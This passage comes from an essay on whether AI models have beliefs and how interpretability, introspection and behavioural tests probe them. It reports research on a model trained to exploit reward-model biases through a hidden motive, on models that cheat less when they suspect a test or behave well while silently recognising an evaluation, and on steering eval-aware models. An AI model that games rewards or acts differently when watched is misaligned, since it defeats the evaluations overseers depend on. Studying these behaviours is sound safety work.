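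What we can't observe here also depends on the theory of belief. Anthropic can read every number in the activations, but a representationalist would still need an account of which states count as believing and which as merely noticing or supposing. An interpretationist would want to know whether the model behaves differently when it takes a scenario to be real, and the NLA rates don't measure that.

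A test in which auditors had to uncover a model's hidden motive raises a similar problem. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study of the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. AI auditors with an NLA discovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Some explanations named the Oxford study, which was not in the NLA's training text. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model trained on those documents, so the name could have come from the verbalizer's own weights. If it did, an auditor could still use the clue, but it would be weaker evidence about what the model was processing at that token.

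### Translation, summary or hypothesis?

If an explanation were a translation, it would have the same content as the activation. Translators sometimes check their work by having someone translate it back, and the reconstructor does something similar. But the NLA trained on falsehoods passed that check almost as well as the ordinary NLA, so passing shows only that the text helps pick out the vector. The explanations don't seem to be summaries either, because a summary may leave things out but shouldn't add anything, and most of their specific details seem to be additions.

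The Anthropic team mostly treats the explanations as hypotheses for other methods to test. In another case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculating tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis tracing the influence of sparse-autoencoder features on the output supported this. Some explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. Someone who read the explanations as a transcript of the model's thoughts could easily have concluded that it had planned to deceive.

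### Asking an oracle

In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name *activation oracle* for a model that answers questions such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" about another model's activations. Researchers train oracles on examples whose answers they already know. For example, they might tell a model to bring up paradoxes in quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation that follows, and train the oracle to say what the model is going to talk about.

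An investigator can ask an oracle exactly what she wants to know, but her question also hints at the answer. If she asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer without using much information from the activation. An NLA receives no such hint. It also doesn't depend on the investigator thinking of the right question, and few people would have thought to ask this one. Another weakness of oracles, which truth probes share, is that they are trained only on examples where researchers already know what the activation should contain.

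Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, starting from their NLAs. Rewording a question could change the scores by about ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but irrelevant answer about memorable brand names. They trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, so better-trained oracles may be more reliable.

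### Words the model is ready to say

Anthropic has also developed a tool that leaves less room for invention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates what words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation at one position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

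$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual last step, which turns a vector into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts removes effects that depend on one unusual context.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". In another test, the model was asked to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out $3^2-2$, and the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

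The researchers then split the activation pattern for each concept into a part they could build from a few of the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The researchers compare the first part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available to many processes in the brain at once.

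The lens is a fixed matrix, so it can't compose a sentence about a white jacket or anything else. A list containing "kill" and "humans" would not show how the concepts fit together, which is the problem Chalmers raises. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that sorts activations into groups, fits a matrix to each, and gives little or no weight to groups that produce poor lists.

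A model can use information even when the word for it is missing from the list. When Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next word of a passage in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared on the list. The word did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events took place. The lens therefore seems to pick out only what the model is ready to talk about, not everything it uses.

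Unlike the NLA rates, the lens results include evidence that the representations affect how the model acts. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" came up during some safety tests, and when the researchers removed the corresponding representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it hadn't before. This fits the claim that the model behaved well partly because it took the scenario to be a test, although removing "fictional" could affect more than that one judgment.

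### Asking the model itself

Models learn from human writing, so they can talk convincingly about their thoughts whatever is happening inside them. Even if a model can report some of its internal states, researchers need a way to check what it says. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a method that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025. He added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations, which he called *concept injection*, and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The researcher knows the right answer, which the model can't find in the text.

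In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) reports that models sometimes detected a concept injected into their activations and named it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, succeeding about one time in five according to IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was in its assistant role, which suggests that the ability comes mainly from the later stages of training.

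Injecting a concept can itself bias the model's answer. Runs without an injection wouldn't reveal this bias, so an absence of false alarms in them is weaker evidence than it seems. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports that injections into the small model Llama 3.1 8B pushed it towards "yes" whatever the question was. A bias towards "yes" can't explain how a model names the right concept, but injecting "lightning" may simply make the word "lightning" more likely. The workspace paper offers some evidence against that explanation. After the researchers injected "lightning" into the user's message, Sonnet 4.5 produced the word when it reported what it had detected, and not earlier in its reply.

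In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for a convincing test of introspection. The model must not be able to pass by using clues in its input, and passing must require it to represent its own representations, not just do the task. They re-examined two kinds of experiment and found that neither met the conditions. In one, models had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations, but classifiers given only the input did equally well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input, so they may have detected that something was odd without detecting that the change was internal.

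Song, Lederman and colleagues set a similar standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a model as introspecting only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. They asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The models could seem to introspect under looser definitions, but they did not meet this one.

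Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters whose replies denied any injection, but whose internal layers showed clear signs of detection that faded towards the end of the calculation. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The signals also carried more information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up from 0.61 bits to 1.05. Identifying nine equally common concepts perfectly would take $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, so the model was still far from that, but a general sense that something was wrong would carry no information about which concept it was.

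In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of these experiments after repeating several of them on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy", partly because a model may deny having noticed anything when it describes itself as an AI without mental states. He also tested explanations that don't involve introspection, and thinks they account for enough of the apparent successes to undermine the general case for it. He still considers the question open, because the models most likely to have the ability belong to the leading companies, and outsiders can't inject anything into them. He thinks researchers inside those companies now need to show that their models are different.

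## How well does belief talk predict behaviour?

Researchers can test whether belief talk is useful by inferring a belief from some of a model's answers and checking whether it predicts the others. This test doesn't depend on the model's reports about its own states, which are unreliable, or on plain-English descriptions of its activations, which are still mostly hypotheses. Interpretationists would say that a model that passed this test has beliefs, and people who reject that theory may still want to know whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behaviour.

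Smolin and Wilder ran a test of this kind. Suppose a model reads the profile of a 70-year-old man with no diagnosis of diabetes or high blood pressure. In separate prompts, researchers ask how likely he is to have chronic kidney disease, whether doctors should screen him for it, and whether to accept a bet that he has it. If the model has a degree of belief that he has the disease, all its answers should depend on that belief, so an observer who has seen a few answers should be able to predict the rest.

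### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder write $z$ for this degree of belief, which runs from 0 (certain that the man is healthy) to 1 (certain that he is ill). Nobody observes $z$ directly, so they treat it as a latent variable, a quantity that an observer estimates from its effects. If $a_j$ is the answer to prompt $j$, their model is

$$z \sim P, \qquad a_j \mid z \sim F_j(z) \quad \text{independently for each } j$$

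Here $P$ describes how common each value of $z$ is across patients, and $F_j$ gives the chance of each answer to prompt $j$ for a given $z$. Independence means that once an observer knows $z$, seeing one answer doesn't help predict another.

This would mean little if $F_j$ could be anything. Sixteen yes-or-no answers form a string such as 1011..., which an observer could read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. That number would encode all the answers, even if the model recommended screening only for patients it had just called healthy. More generally, Wilder writes in a blog essay that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that any behaviour makes sense if the observer may attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to it.

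Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only simple relationships that fit the ordinary meaning of belief. The probabilities that the model states must average out at $z$, and a higher $z$ must make it more likely to choose screening or accept the bet. When a prompt specifies how confident the model should be before it acts, they use the formula

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}\,z - \text{logit}\,\tau], \qquad \text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

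where $\tau$ is the threshold in the instructions, $\beta$ measures how sharply the model responds to the difference between its belief and the threshold, and $\alpha$ is a general bias for or against acting.

The formula is easier to work out in odds. Take $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 4$ and $z = 0.6$, so the odds that the patient is ill are $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. A threshold of 1/3 corresponds to odds of 0.5. The odds of illness are three times that, so the odds of acting are $3^4 = 81$ to 1, a probability of about 0.99. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. The odds of illness are half that, so the odds of acting are $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$, a probability of about 0.06. With $\beta = 0.5$, the two probabilities would be 0.63 and 0.41, so knowing the belief would be much less useful for predicting what the model will do.

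### What the number predicted

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The first used kidney cases from a US health survey. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf. The models read transcripts of games between other AI systems and decided whether to vote out a particular player. In the third, they read about social science experiments and forecast which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

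For each case a model produced 16 outputs. Three were reports of probability (a number, a range and a five-point scale), and one was a plain decision, such as whether to screen. The other 12 were decisions on stated terms, at four levels in each of three framings. The first framing gave a probability threshold. In the second, missing a true case was $r$ times as bad as a false alarm. The third offered a bet that won $r$ points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise. If the probability of illness is $z$, the bet is worth taking when $zr > 1 - z$, or $z > 1/(r+1)$, and the second framing implies the same threshold. With $r = 2$, the model should act under all three framings if the probability is above a third.

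They fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on others. In the main test, they inferred $z$ for a new case from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the reports. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for 60–90% of the variance. Results were much lower for weaker models and generally followed the models' overall ability.

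A stricter test used kinds of prompt left out of the fitting. Smolin and Wilder fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on two framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with domains, or changed both at once. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained about 60–80% of the variance. For example, parameters fitted to such a model's bets on werewolves and experiments predicted fairly well whom it would screen for kidney disease. Predictions worsened much more for weaker models.

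Smolin and Wilder tried a version with two latent numbers, since a model's decisions might depend both on how likely it takes the disease to be and on how cautious it is about a particular patient. They tried another in which choice probabilities could rise along a flexible curve. Neither version predicted noticeably better than the original for any combination of model and domain. This suggests that much of what $z$ fails to explain in weak models is noise, since a hidden second factor that affected many of their answers should have made the two-number version predict better.

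For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is useful to evaluators, who can rarely ask sixteen questions about each claim.

The task is easier than it may sound, because every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering and most of the decisions had a stated or implied probability threshold. A capable model could have estimated the probability afresh each time and then applied the threshold. That would still be acting on a belief in a fairly literal sense, but $z$ would then describe an estimate that the model reliably reproduces, which doesn't require a state that lasts from one prompt to the next. All the thresholds were between 5% and 33.3%, so the 0.75 in the example above is outside the tested range, and the study provides little evidence about decisions that demand high confidence.

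The prompts also gave the models no reason to lie. In Werewolf, they always gave the model the perspective of a non-werewolf player. A model that hid its beliefs might give answers that fell as $z$ rose, which the formulas rule out. The results therefore support the assumption behind lying tests, that models have something like beliefs that a lie could contradict. They don't show that an observer could infer the beliefs of a model that was trying to conceal them.

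### Framing, and gaps between word and deed

Weaker models reacted differently to framings that should have been equivalent. They often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the same decision under a stated threshold, whereas the strongest model kept close to the instructed threshold in every framing. Smolin and Wilder think that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief. Their decisions in each framing still rise with the same $z$, but a belief that comes out as "60%" in a report may not work as 60% in a bet. (A person who dislikes gambling would show a similar pattern.)

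Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared stated probabilities with decisions directly, using diagnostic tasks from four medical settings. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of disease but orders tests for only some of them, and the ones it picks turn out to be ill more often. Its decisions must then contain information that its reports left out. If the stated probability $p$ summarised everything the model was using about the true diagnosis $\theta$, its action $a$ would tell an observer nothing more:

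$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

This test doesn't depend on the model's preferences. An overcautious model that ordered medical tests for every patient it gave more than a 2% chance of disease could pass. But a model that stated random probabilities and acted at random could also pass, since its actions would carry no information about the disease. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require the model's choices to shift consistently as its stated probability rises. They proved that any agent that roughly maximises some utility function must meet both conditions if the probabilities it states are its real beliefs.

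The models failed the first condition, so they had somewhat more information than their statements conveyed, though the gap was small for the strongest models. When Smolin and Wilder applied the same condition to their inferred $z$, the relative leftover dependence was below 5% for highly capable models.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a measure that doesn't need the model to state a number. They ask "Is it the case that $p$?" and compare the probabilities of assent and dissent:

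$$cr(p) = \frac{P(\text{assent})}{P(\text{assent}) + P(\text{dissent})}$$

If the model gives 0.6 to "yes", 0.2 to "no" and the rest to evasions, this measure ignores the evasions and puts its degree of belief at 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Its proponents accept that it fails for a model that has learned to lie. It also relies on a single question, whereas Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy measurement of something that affects many other answers.

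### Consistency checks, from MASK onwards

The MASK benchmark of March 2025 uses a weaker test, requiring only that a model's answers to neutral questions agree with each other. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed it more often. In a separate test, they asked GPT-4o to drop its role and say whether it had lied, and its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases. This is some evidence for the verdicts from outside the benchmark's own procedure, although a model might also confess because the question suggests that it should.

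MASK never counts a statement as a lie when the model's neutral answers disagree with each other, so a model can score as more honest by being less consistent. Since consistency tends to improve with scale, this could partly explain why models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores. Comparing only the cases where every model had a stable belief would help to separate differences in honesty from differences in consistency.

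Other tests check whether a model's belief is consistent with related ones. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for models that accepted "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" but denied that blackbirds have wings. Larger models were somewhat more consistent, though there was no clear trend across companies. Ward and colleagues caution that answers to such questions give only a narrow view of belief.

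*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) estimates how likely a belief is to be "structured" when the model correctly answers the target question and several neighbouring ones. Suppose a model with a structured belief gets each neighbouring question right 95% of the time, and one that has only memorised the target answer gets each right 60% of the time. If the neighbouring answers are independent, five correct ones multiply the odds in favour of a structured belief by $(0.95/0.6)^5 \approx 10$. Repeating the original question five times would give much weaker evidence, because a model that had memorised the answer would also get it right every time.

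A model can change what it has in mind while everything it says remains consistent. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the game of twenty questions, in which the model secretly picks a target and answers yes or no. A model is externally inconsistent if it contradicts an earlier answer, and *implicitly* inconsistent if its answers fit together but its target drifts. For example, the target might change from a dolphin to a whale after the model has said only that the animal is a mammal and lives in the sea. An observer who assumed that the model had a dolphin in mind throughout would predict every answer so far but be wrong about the final target.

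### Probabilities that don't add up

Degrees of belief are supposed to obey the laws of probability. A standard argument for this, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses bets. Suppose that exactly one of two teams will win, and someone gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.5. They would consider 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the first team wins, and 0.50 a fair price for the same ticket on the second. If they buy both, they pay 1.10 and get back exactly 1, whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and a person is vulnerable to one only if their probabilities break these laws.

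In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) designed a test for Dutch books in models' forecasts of future events. One of their questions was whether a forthcoming Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on a review site. A coherent forecaster can't consider this more likely than a score of at least 90%. The researchers asked a model related questions in separate chats to see whether its answers fit a single set of probabilities. They also asked related questions within one chat, which is a less demanding test because the model only has to stay coherent in one context.

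A model can accept a Dutch book and still do well on Smolin and Wilder's test. If its probabilities were all a tenth too high, it would accept a Dutch book every time, but they would still rank patients correctly and predict its decisions. People also misjudge probabilities constantly, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. Accepting a Dutch book seems to be better evidence that a model's belief isn't precise enough to call a probability than that the model has no belief.

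Changes of belief raise a further problem. Suppose a model has seen some results from a biased coin and gives heads a probability of 60% on the next toss. Let it generate that toss itself, add the result to the text and predict again. If it were updating a single set of beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the new prediction would on average equal the old one:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{n+1} \mid \text{tosses so far}] = p_n$$

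If a model predicts coin tosses from a belief about the coin, its predictions should stay the same on average as it generates tosses and conditions on them, because tosses it made up give it no new evidence about the coin. Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that models violate this condition, called the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites their result and studies how a model's predictions drift as it conditions on its own output. This drift matters for assistants that write long chains of reasoning, because their confidence could rise without new evidence.

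*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites research that found no such improvement in Bayesian updating about abstract propositions, although larger models violated other logical and probabilistic axioms less often. Filbry and colleagues also found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, however, recent models calculated the exact probabilities in an invented world of protein classes, and when they could run code, they came close even where no exact formula exists. The researchers supplied the starting probabilities, so the experiment shows that the models can do Bayesian updating when a task calls for it, but it doesn't show that their own opinions change that way.

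### Who holds the belief?

A model could be coherent within one chat but not across several, so it matters what "the model" refers to when an observer says "the model believes". It might be the weights shared by all conversations, a single conversation, or a character the model adopts.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a particular course of reasoning matters. They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times without asking for a number. From each piece of reasoning they sampled five independent probability estimates. They then calculated what share of the variation within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning:

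$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The result was typically around 0.5, meaning that about half the disagreement over whether a given player was a werewolf depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow.

A follow-up experiment generated 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 outputs after each. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still predicted answers given after another to some extent, so instances with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs. Answers given after the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better. Part of this improvement could come from the text itself, since any competent reader would give a high probability after reading that Jamie looks very suspicious. Having a different model continue from the same text would show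 how much of the agreement comes from the instance and how much from the text.

Chalmers considers four candidates for what people talk to: the model, the hardware, the "virtual instance" (the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens) and the thread. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise his argument, the model is a poor candidate because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass through servers in several cities while each server handles many conversations at once. Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues even if the company switches to another model halfway through. Congdon considers the inquiry reasonable but thinks it reaches a dead end.

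Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reject the thread because such a switch loses information held inside the first model. A model generates each new token using keys and values it computed for earlier tokens. When Claude planned to end a line with "rabbit", these keys and values carried the plan forward. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the two words but not the plan, and might write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit." Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation would then contain two minds in succession. They see moving the same model to another server as a much smaller interruption, because the new server usually rebuilds the keys and values from the transcript almost exactly.

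They also take personas seriously. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that researchers can recognise across contexts, such as the helpful assistant or the malicious character that emerges after training on insecure code. In a preliminary experiment, they used a conversation in which Qwen3-32B had gradually come to present itself as a conscious being. They edited only the stored keys and values for the model's own earlier replies, shifting them towards the assistant persona without changing the text. Before the edit, the model answered "Who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. Afterwards, it called itself a language model all ten times. The persona therefore seems to persist partly through the stored keys and values, as well as through the text.

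A mind could also be the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, or the machinery behind a persona wherever that persona appears. Beckmann and Butlin leave the choice open. Personas have more coherent values than whole conversations do, which should make them easier to predict. But a new persona starts out with access to everything the old one stored. Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his skull, also kept his memories, and most people would say he was the same man throughout.

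The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any such holder exists. He argues that the connections between processing steps are too thin for a lasting mind, and that the persisting conversational partner is an illusion. Keeling and Street defend the character against him, and Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks how much information the attention mechanism carries forward.

For predicting behaviour, some beliefs can be better attributed to the weights and others to an instance or a persona. A model will probably give the same answer about Paris in a new conversation, so attributing that belief to the weights loses little. Its opinion about whether Jamie is a werewolf depends on the transcript and the reasoning so far, so it is more natural to attribute that to an instance. A model may claim to be conscious under one persona and not under another. Smolin and Wilder's method could test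 each of these cases by inferring $z$ from one conversation or persona and predicting behaviour in another, but so far they have applied it only to branches of reasoning.

### What a sceptic can grant

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. For example, a simple risk calculator might estimate the probability of kidney disease from a patient's age and medical history, then compare the estimate with a threshold. It would pass the kidney test almost perfectly because the estimate would predict every decision, but few people would say that the calculator believed the patient was ill.

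An interpretationist can reply, as with ELIZA, that a short formula predicts the calculator better than talk of belief does. The sceptic can accept this too and say that the language model is a more versatile calculator. They then disagree about what belief requires beyond predictive success. These experiments give no reason to change their mind to someone who thinks belief requires experience.

Hofweber and colleagues give a different reason for doubt. They think that a state is a belief only if it is defective when false, but a model trained only to continue text can reproduce a popular error and still do what it was trained to do. On their view, standards of rationality don't apply to such a model, so it is *arational* rather than irrational when it contradicts itself. They argue that later training for truthfulness can change this, but acknowledge the objection that such training rewards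 whatever human raters take to be true.

People can be cautious about the word "belief" without having a theory of what belief is. Shanahan says he didn't intend his warnings as a metaphysical position. Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" similarly lets people use belief talk to predict a model's behaviour without claiming that the model really has beliefs.

In the tasks that Smolin and Wilder studied, a capable model's stated probability predicts its choices well, including choices in framings and domains that were left out of the fitting. This makes it harder for a sceptic to maintain that the stated probability is just more text, unconnected with what the model does next.

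## What each form of description commits a speaker to

Smolin and Wilder could test whether models have degrees of belief because they first stated what a belief should predict. Someone who says "the model believed it was being tested" can do the same, but the sentence could mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Suppose a model could have cheated on a coding task but didn't, and an investigator says it worked honestly because it believed it was being tested. She might be describing how the model tends to behave, what she can decode from its activations, what happens when she alters an internal state, or what role that state plays across many tasks. She might also mean literally that the model believed it was being tested. The table compares these five forms of description, using invented numbers.

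| Form | Example | What it predicts | What would refute it | What it leaves out | Does it imply a stored object? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | "On prompts of this kind, the model cheats less when there are signs of a test." | The same difference on new prompts of that kind | No difference on new prompts | Why the behaviour differs, and what happens on other prompts | No |
| Decoding | "A linear probe separates tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.95. A classifier that sees only the words gets 0.70." | Similar accuracy on new transcripts | Failure on new transcripts, or a simple baseline that does as well | Whether the model uses the information | No, only that the activations carry information during the run |
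| Intervention | "Suppressing this direction raises cheating from 7% to 30%. Suppressing random directions doesn't." | The same effect in new runs | No effect, or an equal effect from random directions | What the state is about | No, only a state that has effects while the model runs |
| Role | "This state responds to evidence of a test and guides what the model says and does in many tasks." | Suitable effects in tasks nobody has tried yet | A state that ignores evidence or matters in only one task | Whether playing this role is enough for belief | No, the model may rebuild the state each time |
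| Belief | "The model believed it was being tested." | Many things at once, depending on the model's goals | Repeated failure of those predictions, though theories of belief differ on what counts | The evidence, the method and the range of cases | No, though it is easy to hear it that way |

None of these descriptions commits the investigator to the claim that there is a stored object. To make that claim, she would have to add something, such as that the state persists between conversations and that she can change it without changing other states.

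### The evidence behind each form

A behavioural claim needs a stated range of prompts. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported running Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The post describes the work as very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment. The original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice later became less sure of that and changed the title, while the measurements stayed the same.

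The comparison doesn't show that Fable 5.1 failed to believe it was in a test. It may have accepted the statement and not cared, since a belief about testing affects behaviour only in combination with a goal. Fable 5.2 may also have taken the statement as a hint to behave well, whatever it believed about the environment. Asking a model directly, with a question such as "Does this look like a test?", suggests to it that it is in one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to examine activations instead.

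A claim about decoding needs to specify a method, a baseline and a unit. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that internal evidence suggested the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. In a breakdown by turn, only 6.5% showed such suspicion in the activations but not in the output. Someone could cite either number for how often the model "secretly believed" it was being tested. In another 0.8% of turns, the model voiced a suspicion that the internal analysis had missed, so failing to decode a state doesn't show that it is absent.

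Interventions are easiest to interpret when researchers know what change to expect. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes about the kind of data the code handles) to Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. When they added a steering vector to the model's activations during an evaluation, it acted as if it were deployed.

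For models without such a deliberate habit, the results are less clear. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed sentences about being tested in models' written reasoning, with little effect on behaviour. This is evidence against the claim that those sentences drive the behaviour, but the activations might still carry the suspicion. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which covert behaviour did decrease. The speaker calls this "consistent with" the model caring to some extent about being evaluated, and suggests that the effect may have been incomplete partly because only the visible text was removed.

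Even a successful intervention may not show what a state is about. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument that one standard method of deleting information can't distinguish the content researchers mean to delete from other content that accompanies it. If test transcripts are also unusually tidy, an edit meant to remove "this is a test" might remove "this is tidy".

A claim about role requires evidence from several tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes such a claim about a whole class of representations, which it describes as "available for report, modulation, and flexible internal reasoning". The paper presents this as a claim about function and takes no position on subjective experience. A state that played the role of a belief about testing should become stronger when the model detects signs of a test and weaker when someone explains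 them away. It should also affect the model's statements, plans and risk-taking in tasks that have little else in common. To rule out mere acceptance, the alternative that Friedman and Duede raise, researchers would also have to check that the state doesn't change when only the stakes do.

What a speaker commits to by using the plain belief sentence depends on their theory of belief. But neither interpretationists nor representationalists have to assume that the belief existed before the conversation or will continue after it.

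### When the forms come apart

Suppose that a layer of a model contains two relevant numbers. The number $t$ is 1 if the text looks like a test and 0 if it doesn't, and $f$ is 1 if the user has forbidden shortcuts and 0 otherwise. The chance that the model cheats is

$$P(\text{cheat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-5f+0\cdot t)}}$$

which is about 88% when shortcuts are allowed and 5% when they are forbidden. A probe can read $t$ perfectly, but changing $t$ has no effect because the formula multiplies it by zero. In the terms of Baker and colleagues, $t$ is usable but not used.

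Suppose that tests usually forbid shortcuts and real users rarely do. The model will cheat less in tests, and the probe will predict fairly well which runs are honest. An investigator with only this evidence could easily make the mistake of concluding that the model behaved well *because* it believed it was being tested. She could discover the mistake by changing $t$, or by comparing tests that forbid shortcuts with tests that allow them.

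A model's behaviour can also be stable without any single internal state accounting for it. Imagine a model that cheats on 40% of real tasks but only 5% of tests, whether a test looks like an exam, involves obviously fictional people or mentions a grader. Training has given it a separate habit for each cue, and each habit depends on a different internal state. If researchers suppress the state that responds to exam formatting, cheating rises to 40% on exam-like tests and stays at 5% on the others.

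An interpretationist might still say that this model believes it is being tested, because attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour across all three kinds of test. A new kind of test could show the limits of that description. If the only clue were that a supposedly live website had not changed for a year, a model able to draw a general conclusion from the evidence might cheat less, while the model with three habits would still cheat 40% of the time.

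### Phrases from system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic separated several kinds of claim, and a reader can accept any of them while doubting the others. The model voiced suspicions of being tested more often than earlier models did, which is a claim about behaviour. Its internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", which is a claim about decoding. Anthropic also reported that evaluation awareness had "shown only modest behavioral effects".

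Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section called "Inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness". The title describes an intervention, but it also presupposes that the representations are about evaluation awareness, which the intervention alone may not establish.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists patterns that an AI investigator found by comparing transcripts with readouts from a natural language autoencoder (NLA). In one pattern, the model "thinks it is being evaluated, never says so, and behaves well anyway". This description directly attributes a belief to the model and also makes a claim about its behaviour. In another pattern, the model "acts as if a hidden grader is checking its work".

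That second phrase is worded as a claim about behaviour, but the evidence in the card's example came from the readouts. Over many simulated months, the model talked with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It declined to make major life decisions for the user and kept encouraging them to turn to a therapist and the people in their life. A model with no representation of a grader could have behaved the same way. The card's longer account is more accurate because it attributes the idea of a "graded exercise" to the NLA explanations.

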